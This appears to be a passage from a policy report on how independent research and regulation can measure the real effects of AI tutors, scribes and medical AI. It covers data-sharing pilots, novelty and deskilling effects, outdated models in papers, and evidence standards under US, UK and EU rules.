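Independent researchers can run their own trials of a product, but they usually can't see how millions of people use it. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the digital rights organisation CDT, recommends three ways to change this. Users could donate their conversations, and companies could publish regular reports on use or share data directly with researchers.

In 2026, Anthropic piloted a form of direct sharing with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, each of which studied about 250,000 conversations (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The company believes this was the first time outsiders had published independent research on an AI company's own usage data.

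The researchers wrote the questions but never saw the conversations. Claude read each conversation and answered the questions, and the researchers received summaries and totals. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

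The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time than older ones.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the company chose groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, kept the raw data, and made the final decision about what to share. The data came from individual users' accounts, not business customers', so they can't show how Claude affects work inside most companies that pay for it.

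Anthropic also removed or edited some of the categories into which Claude had sorted the conversations, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. These categories covered between 3% and 4.3% of conversations in each study. The changes could completely hide a rare behaviour, but they could hardly affect a finding about half of all conversations. If 50% of the remaining conversations in the Stanford study had some feature, the true share would be between about 48% and 52%, whatever the missing ones contained. Anthropic told the researchers which categories it had changed and why, and published the same data it gave them.

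Errors are harder to detect. Claude's answers depend on how researchers phrase a question, and it will usually find a problem in a conversation if asked to name one. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading categories. Researchers could test their questions on a public set of conversations, but these were more casual than Claude's usual ones, and some questions that worked well there failed on the real data.

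METR's study also relies on Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Claude's estimates correlated with the times developers had taken in an earlier study. This supports the estimates of which tasks take longer, but not of the total time saved, because estimates that were all double the true times would correlate just as well.

Even full access to conversations would not show how AI affects what people achieve. Researchers would need random assignment and outcomes measured outside the conversations, as in the study Fan proposes for learning. Anthropic's pilot had neither, but it showed that a company can let outsiders choose the questions without giving them its users' conversations.

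## How effects change as users adapt and tools improve

Even an accurate study by an independent team can mislead later readers, because the effect it measured may have changed since. Users may tire of a tool, get better at using it or lose skills they no longer practise, and the company may replace the tool with a better one. Most of the trials described so far lasted less than a year, and some only an hour or two, so they could capture only some of these changes.

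| Process | What happens over time | How a short study tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Early enthusiasm fades | Overstates the benefit |
| Learning | Early costs fall as users gain experience | Understates the benefit |
| Loss of skill or vigilance | Harms grow | Overstates the benefit |
| Replacement of the tool | A better version arrives | Usually understates what the current tool can do |

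These processes often happen at the same time, and a study measures only their combined effect. Randomly assigning starting dates can partly separate them. Suppose a company gives a tool to some teams in January, to others in May, and to a third group not at all. In June, the January and May teams use the same version, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from their experience with it. If the tool has a larger effect on the May teams in their first month than it had on the January teams in theirs, the tool has probably improved or the work has changed.

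### Novelty

People may try harder with a tool because it is new. The education researcher Richard Clark made this argument about computers in *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media* (1983), using a review by Kulik, Bangert and Williams of computer-based teaching in secondary schools. In that review, the average gain was 0.56 standard deviations in studies of up to four weeks, 0.3 in studies of five to eight weeks, and 0.2 in longer ones.

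A novelty effect would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the studies. Short studies may have been smaller or used tests that closely matched the lessons, and either would inflate their results. The review did not follow the same pupils as their enthusiasm faded.

Research on university students did not show the same decline. *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching* (Kulik, Kulik and Cohen, 1980) pooled 59 evaluations and found a small but significant gain in achievement. Clark noted that studies in the review lasting an hour or two found about the same effect as those lasting a whole semester. He suggested that computers were less of a novelty to these students.

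To see how much novelty could matter, suppose an AI tutor has a lasting effect of 0.05 SD, plus a novelty boost that starts at 0.3 SD and halves every four weeks. The average effect over a study of *T* weeks is

*0.05 + 0.3 × (4 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/4)) ÷ T*

This gives about 0.27 SD for a four-week study and 0.10 SD for a 32-week study. Even the longer study's estimate is twice the lasting effect, because its average includes the early weeks. Measuring the last few weeks separately, much as Demirer and colleagues did in their GitHub study, would avoid this, since the boost has shrunk to about 0.001 SD by week 32.

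Recent studies of AI in maths show larger effects with more use, the opposite of Clark's pattern. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate in the latest version of their meta-analysis an effect of 0.39 SD for one hour of total session time, and a further 0.14 SD each time the hours double (interval 0.06 to 0.22). The previous version also found larger effects in longer programmes. If novelty produced most of the gains, the shortest studies should have found the largest effects.

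Novelty may still play a part, because pupils who spend more hours with a useful tutor should learn more in total even if they gain less from each hour. The longer studies may also have differed in other ways, such as how much a teacher was involved. For a 12-hour programme, the estimates imply a gain of 0.39 + 0.14 × log₂(12) ≈ 0.89 SD. That is more than twice the 0.38 SD estimated in the Sierra Leone report for pupils who completed 12 hours, so a school should not use this relationship to predict its own results.

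### Learning

New users often work more slowly at first because they have to learn which tasks suit a tool and how to check its output. As a result, a short study can find that a tool does harm even if it is useful once people have learned to use it.

Suppose an assistant makes people 20% slower at first but eventually saves them 20% of their time, and the gap between its current and eventual effect halves every four weeks. People are back to their original speed by week four, but they don't make up the time they lost until about week nine. The table shows what studies of different lengths would report for this assistant and for the tutor in the earlier example.

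| Length of study | Tutor with a novelty boost | Assistant that takes time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | +0.27 SD | 9% more time |
| 8 weeks | +0.21 SD | 2% more time |
| 16 weeks | +0.15 SD | 6% less time |
| 32 weeks | +0.10 SD | 13% less time |
| Lasting effect | +0.05 SD | 20% less time |

A buyer who saw only the four-week results would choose the tutor and reject the assistant.

The effect of users' learning is hard to separate from other changes. Gains grew over time at the software company that He and colleagues studied and, apparently, at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. But both organisations also made other changes, such as automating code review and coaching staff. Between METR's two experiments, the developers gained experience and the tools improved, so the trials can't show how much each contributed to the difference in results.

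A company can also blame any disappointing result on users who have not yet learned to use its product. This explanation is testable if the company states beforehand how long learning should take and how large the benefit should be by then.

### Loss of skill or vigilance

People who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. They may lose a skill through lack of practice, or keep the skill but pay less attention because they expect the AI to catch what they miss. Some evidence of the second comes from He and colleagues, who found that human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

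The best-known evidence of a decline comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined the records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

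The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or include a comparison group that never used it, so the season, a change in the kinds of patients or some other trend could explain part of the drop. The confidence interval for the 6-point drop matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent. Since only 19 doctors performed them, the true uncertainty is probably larger. The review found no other study with direct evidence on this question.

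If the decline is real, it could also make trials of AI misleading. In a hypothetical example, doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI. After some months of use, they find adenomas in 27% of patients with AI and 22% without it. A trial at that point, with the same doctors examining both groups, would show a gain of 5 percentage points from AI, even though the doctors found adenomas in slightly more patients before they started using it. A long trial would not solve this problem unless it included doctors who never use AI.

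A later study in Norway found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
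|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Once AI was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (3% higher, with an interval from 21% lower to 34% higher). This estimate adjusts for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, but not for differences in patients. AI therefore helped these doctors while they used it, but there was no clear sign that it had taught them to find more polyps on their own.

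The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill among experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. At the bottom of that range, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%. If experienced doctors in both countries had lost the same amount of skill, the two estimates would differ this much by chance about one time in 14.

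The studies also tested doctors in different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of skill. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, so doctors may get used to searching less widely.

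Practice could also hide a loss of skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors performed their last colonoscopies in the study about 17 months after their first, on average, and might have improved over that time even without AI. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after hospitals introduced AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it, but they studied only six doctors.

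### Tests of outdated models

AI companies release better models while researchers are still running their studies, writing them up and getting them through peer review. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far academic papers fall behind. It used a language model to screen 112,303 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, and identified 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, education and programming.

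They compared models using an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. For each paper they calculated

*gap = score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test − score of the best model tested*

The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap grew by about 4 points a year and was largest in education, at 12.63 points.

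The gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, and only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. If testing took place a year before publication, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, because the best available model was weaker then. If it took place on the day of publication, the median gap rises to 14.84 points. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers stated dates much more often than programming researchers.

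The gap is larger by the time a paper reaches readers, because models keep improving during review. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models in newly published papers with the best model available in the month of publication, so they didn't have to guess when testing took place. The average gap grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 points in April 2026. Among papers published in early 2026, the most common main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

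Many papers also leave out details that could change the result. Only 21% of papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode stated whether it was on. Some papers mention only "ChatGPT" without giving a version. Gringras and Salahshoor treated these as GPT-3.5, and assigning versions by date instead lowers the median gap to 9.01 points.

These omissions matter more when a paper draws conclusions about AI in general. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts did so (interval 47.3% to 57.9%), and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% a year. For example, researchers might test a small, cheap model without web search or reasoning and conclude that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who read only the abstract could reasonably think the conclusion applied to the best current models.

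Outdated models do not seem to explain why some papers are negative about AI and others positive. After adjustment for field and year, both groups had tested models that were about equally far behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor also point out that using an older model does not in itself make a finding wrong. They did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

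The audit is mainly about what models can do, and a more capable model does not always help its users more. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people made no better decisions with the chatbots that scored higher when tested without users. An old trial may therefore understate a tool's capability without understating its effect.

*Looking Beyond the Hype* (Bauer, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of AI systems' performance become outdated quickly, while studies that explain how AI helps or hinders learning may remain useful. For example, GPT-4 is obsolete, but the Turkish trial's evidence that the instructions given to an AI tutor can determine whether pupils learn may still apply to newer models.

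### Reviews that are updated continuously

Reviews can be even more out of date than the studies they cover. Strohmaier and colleagues try to avoid this by searching for new studies of AI in maths every two months and publishing a revised meta-analysis. Their first version, in January 2026, pooled 15 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 SD. By September the average was 0.57 SD across 34 studies, and in November it was 0.52 SD across 37.

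Repeatedly testing the data for significance makes false positives more likely. If a treatment has no effect and researchers run a standard significance test after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Strohmaier and colleagues therefore use Bayesian methods, which update the estimate and its uncertainty as evidence arrives instead of applying a new pass-or-fail test each time.

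Regular updates also allow quick corrections. Between September and November, the team removed one study because they had misclassified its control group and a second because it used another team's data without acknowledgement. Wang and Fan's meta-analysis, by contrast, remained in the literature for almost a year before the journal retracted it.

A continuously updated review can only be as current as the studies in it. Of the 37 studies in the November version, 28 used technology from 2024 or earlier. The rise from 0.31 to 0.52 SD is inconclusive evidence that newer AI tutors produce larger effects, because the newer studies also covered different pupils and teaching methods.

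Frequent updates also don't improve the underlying studies. Researchers did not assign pupils or classes at random in 17 of the 37 studies. Effects also vary so much that a new result could plausibly fall anywhere between about −0.6 and 1.7 SD. Only three of the studies tested pupils again after a delay, so even the latest version provides little evidence about whether the gains last.

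## What evidence policymakers should require

Policymakers can't wait for researchers to agree on AI's effects, because the tools keep changing during the studies. They can decide what a seller must show before a school or hospital uses its product, and what everyone must measure afterwards. Current rules in education and medicine rarely require strong evidence that an AI system benefits the people it is meant to help.

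### What current rules ask for

In the United States, the Every Student Succeeds Act sorts school programmes into four tiers by the strength of their evidence. The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) sets out the legal definitions. Tier 1 requires at least one well-run experiment that found a statistically significant benefit. Tier 2 accepts a study with a similar but non-randomised comparison group, and tier 3 accepts a correlational study that adjusts for selection bias. Tier 4 requires only a research-based reason to expect a benefit and ongoing efforts to measure it. According to the California Department of Education, school improvement funds can pay only for programmes in tiers 1 to 3, but the Act's other main funding programmes also accept tier 4.

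The first three tiers require proof of benefit, but one positive study is enough. If twenty districts each test the same useless product, the chance that at least one finds a significant benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%. The legal definition also doesn't specify a product version, so a 2020 study of maths software could still count as evidence for that software after it has gained a chatbot.

The department has stricter rules for its competitive grants. In the top two tiers, the evidence must cover at least 350 people at more than one site and include no significant harm that overrides the benefit. The harm condition would matter for a tool like GPT Base, which raised practice scores but lowered exam scores in the Turkish trial. Under the basic legal definition, a vendor could try to rely on the practice scores alone. Other buyers may follow the grant rules but don't have to.

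Schools can look up studies in the U.S. Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews research on individual products as well as general teaching methods. Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026) describes a proposal to narrow the clearinghouse to practice guides and other tools that teachers are likely to use. The proposal came after more than 100 jobs were cut at the department's research institute. Cara Jackson, who contributed to the proposal, worries that too much emphasis on speed could lead to more correlational studies and help vendors make misleading claims. The department has published the proposal but has not committed to it.

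The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI systems that count as medical devices. It has authorised about 1,450 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), mostly through a route called 510(k). A company using this route must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* defines this as being as safe and effective as the older device. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes safety and effectiveness as the basis of all its reviews. But companies can often show equivalence without a trial on patients, and the older device may never have had one either. High-risk devices need their own clinical evidence, but few AI systems are in that class.

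Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's summaries for 691 AI devices it had cleared by July 2023. Only 368 summaries stated a study design, and six of those described a randomised trial. Three of the 691 summaries reported patient outcomes. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

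Both counts leave out some evidence. Lin and colleagues found published research on 272 of their devices, even where the FDA's summary was uninformative. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links on the FDA's own pages, so they will have missed trials that hospitals ran after a device went on sale. Their figure of three is therefore better evidence of what the FDA requires than of what researchers know.

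FDA clearance does not show whether an AI system that finds more polyps also prevents cancer, or whether doctors ignore most of its advice. The FDA also judges a device at one point in time. Companies can describe planned changes in their application and then make them without applying again. This lets them improve a product quickly, but older test results may no longer apply to it.

Some health software needs no FDA clearance. The law excludes software for administration and patient records, and some decision support whose reasoning a clinician can check. An AI scribe that only drafts notes would probably fall outside the FDA's remit. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on decision support, promising to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift.

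As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. It has since asked for comments on a possible approach, modelled on how doctors qualify, in which companies would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use, with monitoring after sale in proportion to the risk. The clinical step matters most, because Bean and colleagues found that chatbots that scored higher when tested alone did not help people make better decisions. A test in which experts enter perfect case descriptions would not reveal that problem.

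Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) comes closer to requiring evidence of benefit. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* divides products into three groups by what they do. For those that diagnose, treat or guide care, NICE asks for studies of effectiveness, evidence that the benefits occur in ordinary use, and a plan to track use and performance over time. But the framework is guidance for buyers and companies, not a legal condition for sale. NICE also asks for much less evidence for products that only save staff time, so an AI scribe with exaggerated time savings could meet the standard.

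The EU's AI Act mainly covers safety, fundamental rights and documentation. Its high-risk category includes systems that decide admissions or evaluate learning, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. For these systems, companies must manage risks, check training data, keep technical records, allow human oversight, declare accuracy, and monitor the system after sale. The Act doesn't require them to show that pupils learn more or patients live longer, although separate EU rules on medical devices require a clinical evaluation. An AI tutor that explains maths without assessing pupils may not be high-risk.

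These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rule | What it mainly demands | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| ESSA, tiers 1–3 | One study showing a benefit | Other studies that found none; later changes to the product |
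| ESSA, tier 4 | A reason to expect a benefit, and a plan to measure it | A product that doesn't work |
| FDA 510(k) clearance | Safety and effectiveness similar to an older device | More disease found without better health |
| NICE framework | Benefit, if the product diagnoses, treats or guides care | Exaggerated time savings; buyers who don't follow it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Safety, respect for rights and documentation | A well-documented product with no benefit |

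### States that bought AI tutors first

Several US states paid for AI tutors before anyone had published a large trial of them. K-12 Dive reports that Arizona invested $1.5 million in Khanmigo in 2024, and that 170,000 pupils, 16% of those in its public schools, were using it by October 2025. The results of the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo did not come out until August 2026. Iowa started a $3 million project with the reading tutor Amira in 2024, and Maryland licensed Khanmigo for 4,350 pupils over two years.

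Buying early may have been reasonable. If Arizona's $1.5 million covered all 170,000 pupils, the tutor cost roughly $9 each, so even a small gain could justify the expense, and a state can cancel a licence. But a purchase on this scale is also a good opportunity to measure the tutor's effect, and a state loses that opportunity if it gives access to everyone who asks. Schools that volunteer first will often have keener teachers, so comparing them with other schools is a poor way to measure that effect.

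Quick launches can also make a product less likely to succeed. Indiana ran a one-year AI tutoring programme at 112 schools in 2023–24, and pupils used the tutors less than the schools had requested. The state partly blamed the fast start and late training. Virginia, which must now run its own pilot under a new state law, could still avoid these problems.

Digital Promise's *What Does EdTech Recommended Dosage Look Like in Real Classrooms?* reports that fewer than a third of districts collect any data on how often pupils use their software or how well it works. Digital Promise, an education non-profit, promotes contracts in which vendors state the recommended amount of use in advance and supply data to track it.

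Such contracts would expose low use, but they can't show a product's effect without a comparison group. A district that pays a bonus whenever heavy users improve may be paying for progress those pupils would have made anyway. Digital Promise also recommends letting districts remove pupils who "should not be counted" from reports on use. That is sensible for pupils the tool was never meant for, but a vendor could also use it to remove pupils who gave up.

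### Standards for running and reporting trials

Researchers already have a checklist for reporting trials of medical AI. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to a checklist that medical journals widely use. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* explains, the additions include the system's version, its training data, its updates and how people worked with it. A companion checklist, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan that researchers write before a trial.

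The CONSORT-AI reporting checklist requires a paper to state which version of an AI system its participants used, so "ChatGPT" alone would not be enough. But a trial can report everything properly and still be too small, or compare extra lessons using AI with no extra lessons. Requiring the checklist makes such flaws easier to see but does not prevent them.

*Principles and Guidelines* proposes 33 guidelines for designing, analysing and reporting trials of any AI system. Under these guidelines, researchers should register their plans, choose one main outcome in advance, and make the effect of assignment their main result. They should track what people in both groups actually use, look for harms such as loss of skill, and say who controlled the design and publication. They should also disclose any support, including free access, from the company whose product they are testing.

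Under the framework's template for stating results, the Khanmigo finding would read roughly as follows: among pupils behind in maths at 18 Tennessee middle schools, assignment to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores on the district's test by 0.08 SD (interval 0.00 to 0.16) in the second year, compared with the usual remedial lessons. Unlike "AI tutor raises scores", this wording would let a buyer see at once that the trial did not separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of the practice software. Claims about other pupils or products need more evidence.

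The most demanding guideline lowers the p-value threshold for statistical significance from the usual 0.05 to 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct repeats of earlier trials and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

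*Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposes the stricter threshold of 0.005, arguing that the usual 0.05 lets through too many false discoveries when most of the ideas researchers test are wrong. Suppose 110 products each go through a trial with 80% power, and only 10 have any effect. With a threshold of 0.05, about 8 of those 10 will produce a significant result, but so will about 5 of the 100 that do nothing, so about 5 of the 13 significant results (38%) are false. With a threshold of 0.005 and the same power, only about 0.5 of 8.5 (6%) are.

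The benefit is smaller if more products work. If half of them do, only about 6% of significant results are false even at the usual threshold. Nobody knows what share of AI tutors or AI scribes work, and it probably differs between the two.

The cost is easier to calculate. Keeping 80% power at the stricter threshold takes about 70% more participants. In the sample-size formula for coding trials, 1.96 becomes 2.81, so the number needed rises by a factor of

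*(2.81 + 0.84)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.7*

If researchers can't recruit more people, statistical power falls from 80% to about 50%, so about half of all trials of a product that works as expected will miss its effect.

Several well-known results would fail the stricter test. The p-values here are approximate and come from the published intervals or standard errors.

| Trial | Result | p-value | Below 0.005? |
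|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Developers 56% faster | 0.001 | Yes |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers 19% slower | 0.03 | No |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT Base lowered exam scores | 0.02 | No |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Gemini raised maths scores | 0.03 | No |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised maths scores | 0.04 | No |
| Hernström and colleagues | AI found 29% more breast cancers | 0.002 | Yes |

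Peng and colleagues' result meets the strict threshold for statistical significance and METR's does not, even though METR tested real work and Peng and colleagues used a toy exercise. The breast cancer result also meets it, but that result measures cancers found, not deaths prevented. A strict threshold helps policymakers rule out chance, but it does not fix a poor comparison or the wrong choice of outcome. Benjamin and colleagues themselves say the threshold is not a standard "for policy action".

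Another guideline is too lenient. When the likely effect size is unknown, it recommends planning for 0.3 to 0.4 SD, which it describes as conservative but which is very optimistic for an AI tutor. A trial designed to detect 0.3 SD at the 0.005 threshold needs about 300 pupils per group. If the true effect is 0.07 SD, that trial has about a 2.5% chance of detecting it, and any significant gain will be at least three times the true effect.

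*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following its framework improves research, and recommends expert review and pilots before anyone uses it for policy decisions. A government could reasonably adopt the well-established parts now, such as registering studies and analyzing participants by their assigned group, without making all 33 guidelines compulsory.

### The argument about waiting for evidence

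Good trials take time, which delays any benefits. The Swedish mammography trial began in April 2021, and its main result appeared in 2026. If the AI was as safe as it now seems, clinics elsewhere spent those years paying radiologists for unnecessary readings. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want much stronger evidence before and after clearance, concede that a product version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. Requiring a five-year trial of every version would in practice ban products that change every few months.

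Acting on weak evidence also has lasting consequences. Three years after Epic released a better version of its sepsis alert, more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Once staff have trained on a system and use it daily, replacing it is slow even when it costs little.

Promising first results often shrink in later trials. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, tested Accelerated Reader, a web-based reading programme, twice. Pupils made three months of extra progress in the first trial but none in a later trial under more ordinary conditions. A second trial can also give buyers more confidence. In both trials of another programme, Stop and Think, pupils made two months of extra progress in science.

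Bad evidence can lead to bad restrictions as well as bad purchases. K-12 Dive reports growing political support for limiting educational technology, including AI tools for younger pupils. A legislator who read only the GPT Base result from Turkey might ban chatbots from maths lessons. That ban would also cover GPT Tutor, which did little or no harm in the same trial, and Guided Learning, which raised scores in Sierra Leone.

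Researchers had a similar argument in 2025 about "evidence-based AI policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, accepts that evidence is essential but objects to making regulators wait for a great deal of it before acting. The available evidence is likely to understate certain risks because some harms are hard to measure or have no precedent, and because companies control much of the information about their systems. The paper compares calls for more proof to the way tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

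In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues put more emphasis on the danger of making policy before the science supports it. They argue that rules should reflect scientific understanding instead of hype, and that what counts as credible evidence needs to be defined first. A government that regulates an imagined risk may burden useful products and overlook harms that are already happening.

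The two papers differ less in what they recommend. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for policies that would produce evidence, including registering AI models, assessing risks independently and reporting incidents. Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers. Both papers are mainly about the risks of powerful AI models, but the same approach works for a school district, which can make data collection a condition of buying an AI product.

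Who has to provide the evidence matters as much as how much is required. The vendor bears the burden of uncertainty if a school demands strong evidence before buying an AI tutor, but pupils bear it if a legislature demands strong evidence before restricting the tutor. Casper and colleagues' objection therefore applies much more strongly to high standards for regulation than to high standards for public spending. A government can consistently require good evidence of benefit before a large purchase and act on weaker evidence of a serious possible harm, provided it reviews the restriction later.

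### A graded standard

The standard proposed here combines parts of existing rules with lessons from the trials. No government has adopted it as a whole. It requires more evidence for systems that could do more harm or whose harm would be harder to reverse.

| Possible harm | Example | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to reverse | A scribe whose notes a doctor checks; a coding assistant with normal code review | Security and accuracy checks; a contract that the buyer can end quickly | Access by lot for the first few months, and a sample of the work checked for errors |
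| Moderate, or slow to notice | An AI tutor in ordinary lessons | An independent trial with a test taken without AI | Staged rollout by lot, large enough to detect a realistic effect |
| Serious or hard to reverse | AI that replaces one of two radiologists | Validation on local patients, and a randomised trial that rules out a meaningful increase in harm | Long-term follow-up of patients, and a plan for returning to the old system |

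Buyers should classify the planned use rather than the product, because the same product can move between levels. An AI scribe becomes more dangerous if doctors stop checking its notes, and an AI tutor matters more if a school uses it to replace a teacher.

A staged rollout in random order is the main way to get evidence without a long delay. Few organisations can give a new system to everybody on the same day, so some people have to wait anyway. Choosing the order at random takes little extra effort, is arguably fairer than favouring the best-connected schools, and creates a comparison group. It works best if the waiting group keeps whatever help it already had, so that the trial compares AI tutoring with that help.

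Before randomly choosing who will be offered the system, the buyer should publish the main outcome and the planned analysis, so that no one can pick the most flattering result later. The main result should cover everyone who was offered the system, so that a vendor can't report only on the 5% who used it as recommended. If the system is meant to teach people, they should take the test without it. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool should instead measure how well doctors perform with it, as well as patients' health wherever a trial can be large enough to detect a difference.

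The vendor should name the version and settings at the start and report every later change. For most software, recording the date of each update is enough. Freezing a product for a year would make the evidence easier to interpret but might deny users important improvements. After a major change, such as a new underlying model, the vendor could randomly assign half of users to the old version and half to the new one for a few weeks. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the earlier trial would still show how the old version compared with no AI.

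People whose pay doesn't depend on the sale of the AI system should choose what to measure, hold the data and run the analysis. The vendor can pay for the study and check it for factual mistakes, but it should have no power to delay or stop publication. Some of these limits should also apply to buyers, since an official who has announced a large purchase may not want to hear that it failed.

Finally, each approval or contract should have a renewal date shortly after the results are due. Without one, nobody has to decide anything when disappointing results arrive, and an old system can stay in use for years. For an AI tutor or scribe, one or two years seems reasonable. A regulator might set a longer period for a cancer-screening system because the important outcomes take longer to appear. It might still ask for reports on errors every few months.

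Abulibdeh and colleagues have proposed a similar sequence for medical devices: tests on existing data from varied patients, then a study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and finally a trial of at least 2,000 people that measures patients' health. The staged approach makes sense, but the required number of people shouldn't be fixed, because detecting a small change in a rare outcome takes a larger trial. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, a trial with 1,000 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI cuts that rate to about 0.6%. The second trial in Nairobi had almost 10,000 patients and was still too small to detect a modest benefit.

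A small district or clinic can't meet these requirements alone. With 500 pupils in each group, a district can reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 SD or more. It could join a trial with other districts, or rely on one that a national body has run. Schwartz and Waters propose a shared testing service so that each organisation doesn't have to build its own. But they would run the service themselves, and its first tests would use online panels instead of real workplaces.

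In May 2026, England's Department for Education and the Education Endowment Foundation launched a programme of up to 100 quick evaluations of educational technology, followed by up to 15 randomised trials or similarly thorough studies of the most promising products. This should weed out products that teachers can't use, and it doesn't make every vendor wait for a full trial.

The quick evaluations will probably exaggerate the effects of the winners, though. Suppose the 100 products have true effects that average 0.05 SD and vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each quick evaluation has a standard error of 0.15. The 15 products with the highest estimates would have an average estimated effect of about 0.30 SD but an average true effect of only about 0.07 SD, so most of their apparent success would be luck. The second stage therefore needs trials large enough to detect a true effect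 of about 0.07 SD, and schools should not buy products based on first-stage results.

### How a state could test an AI tutor

Suppose a state wants to offer an AI maths tutor and expects it to raise scores by 0.07 SD, about as much as the Khanmigo trial found. If the state assigns pupils individually, the usual formula for 80% power gives

*2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.07² ≈ 3,200 pupils per group*

Assigning individual pupils in the same classroom may be impractical, because they share teachers and can look at each other's screens. Assigning whole schools avoids this but needs many more pupils, since those at the same school tend to have similar scores. If 15% of the variation in scores is between schools and each school has 100 pupils in the trial, the number needed rises by a factor of

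*1 + (100 − 1) × 0.15 ≈ 16*

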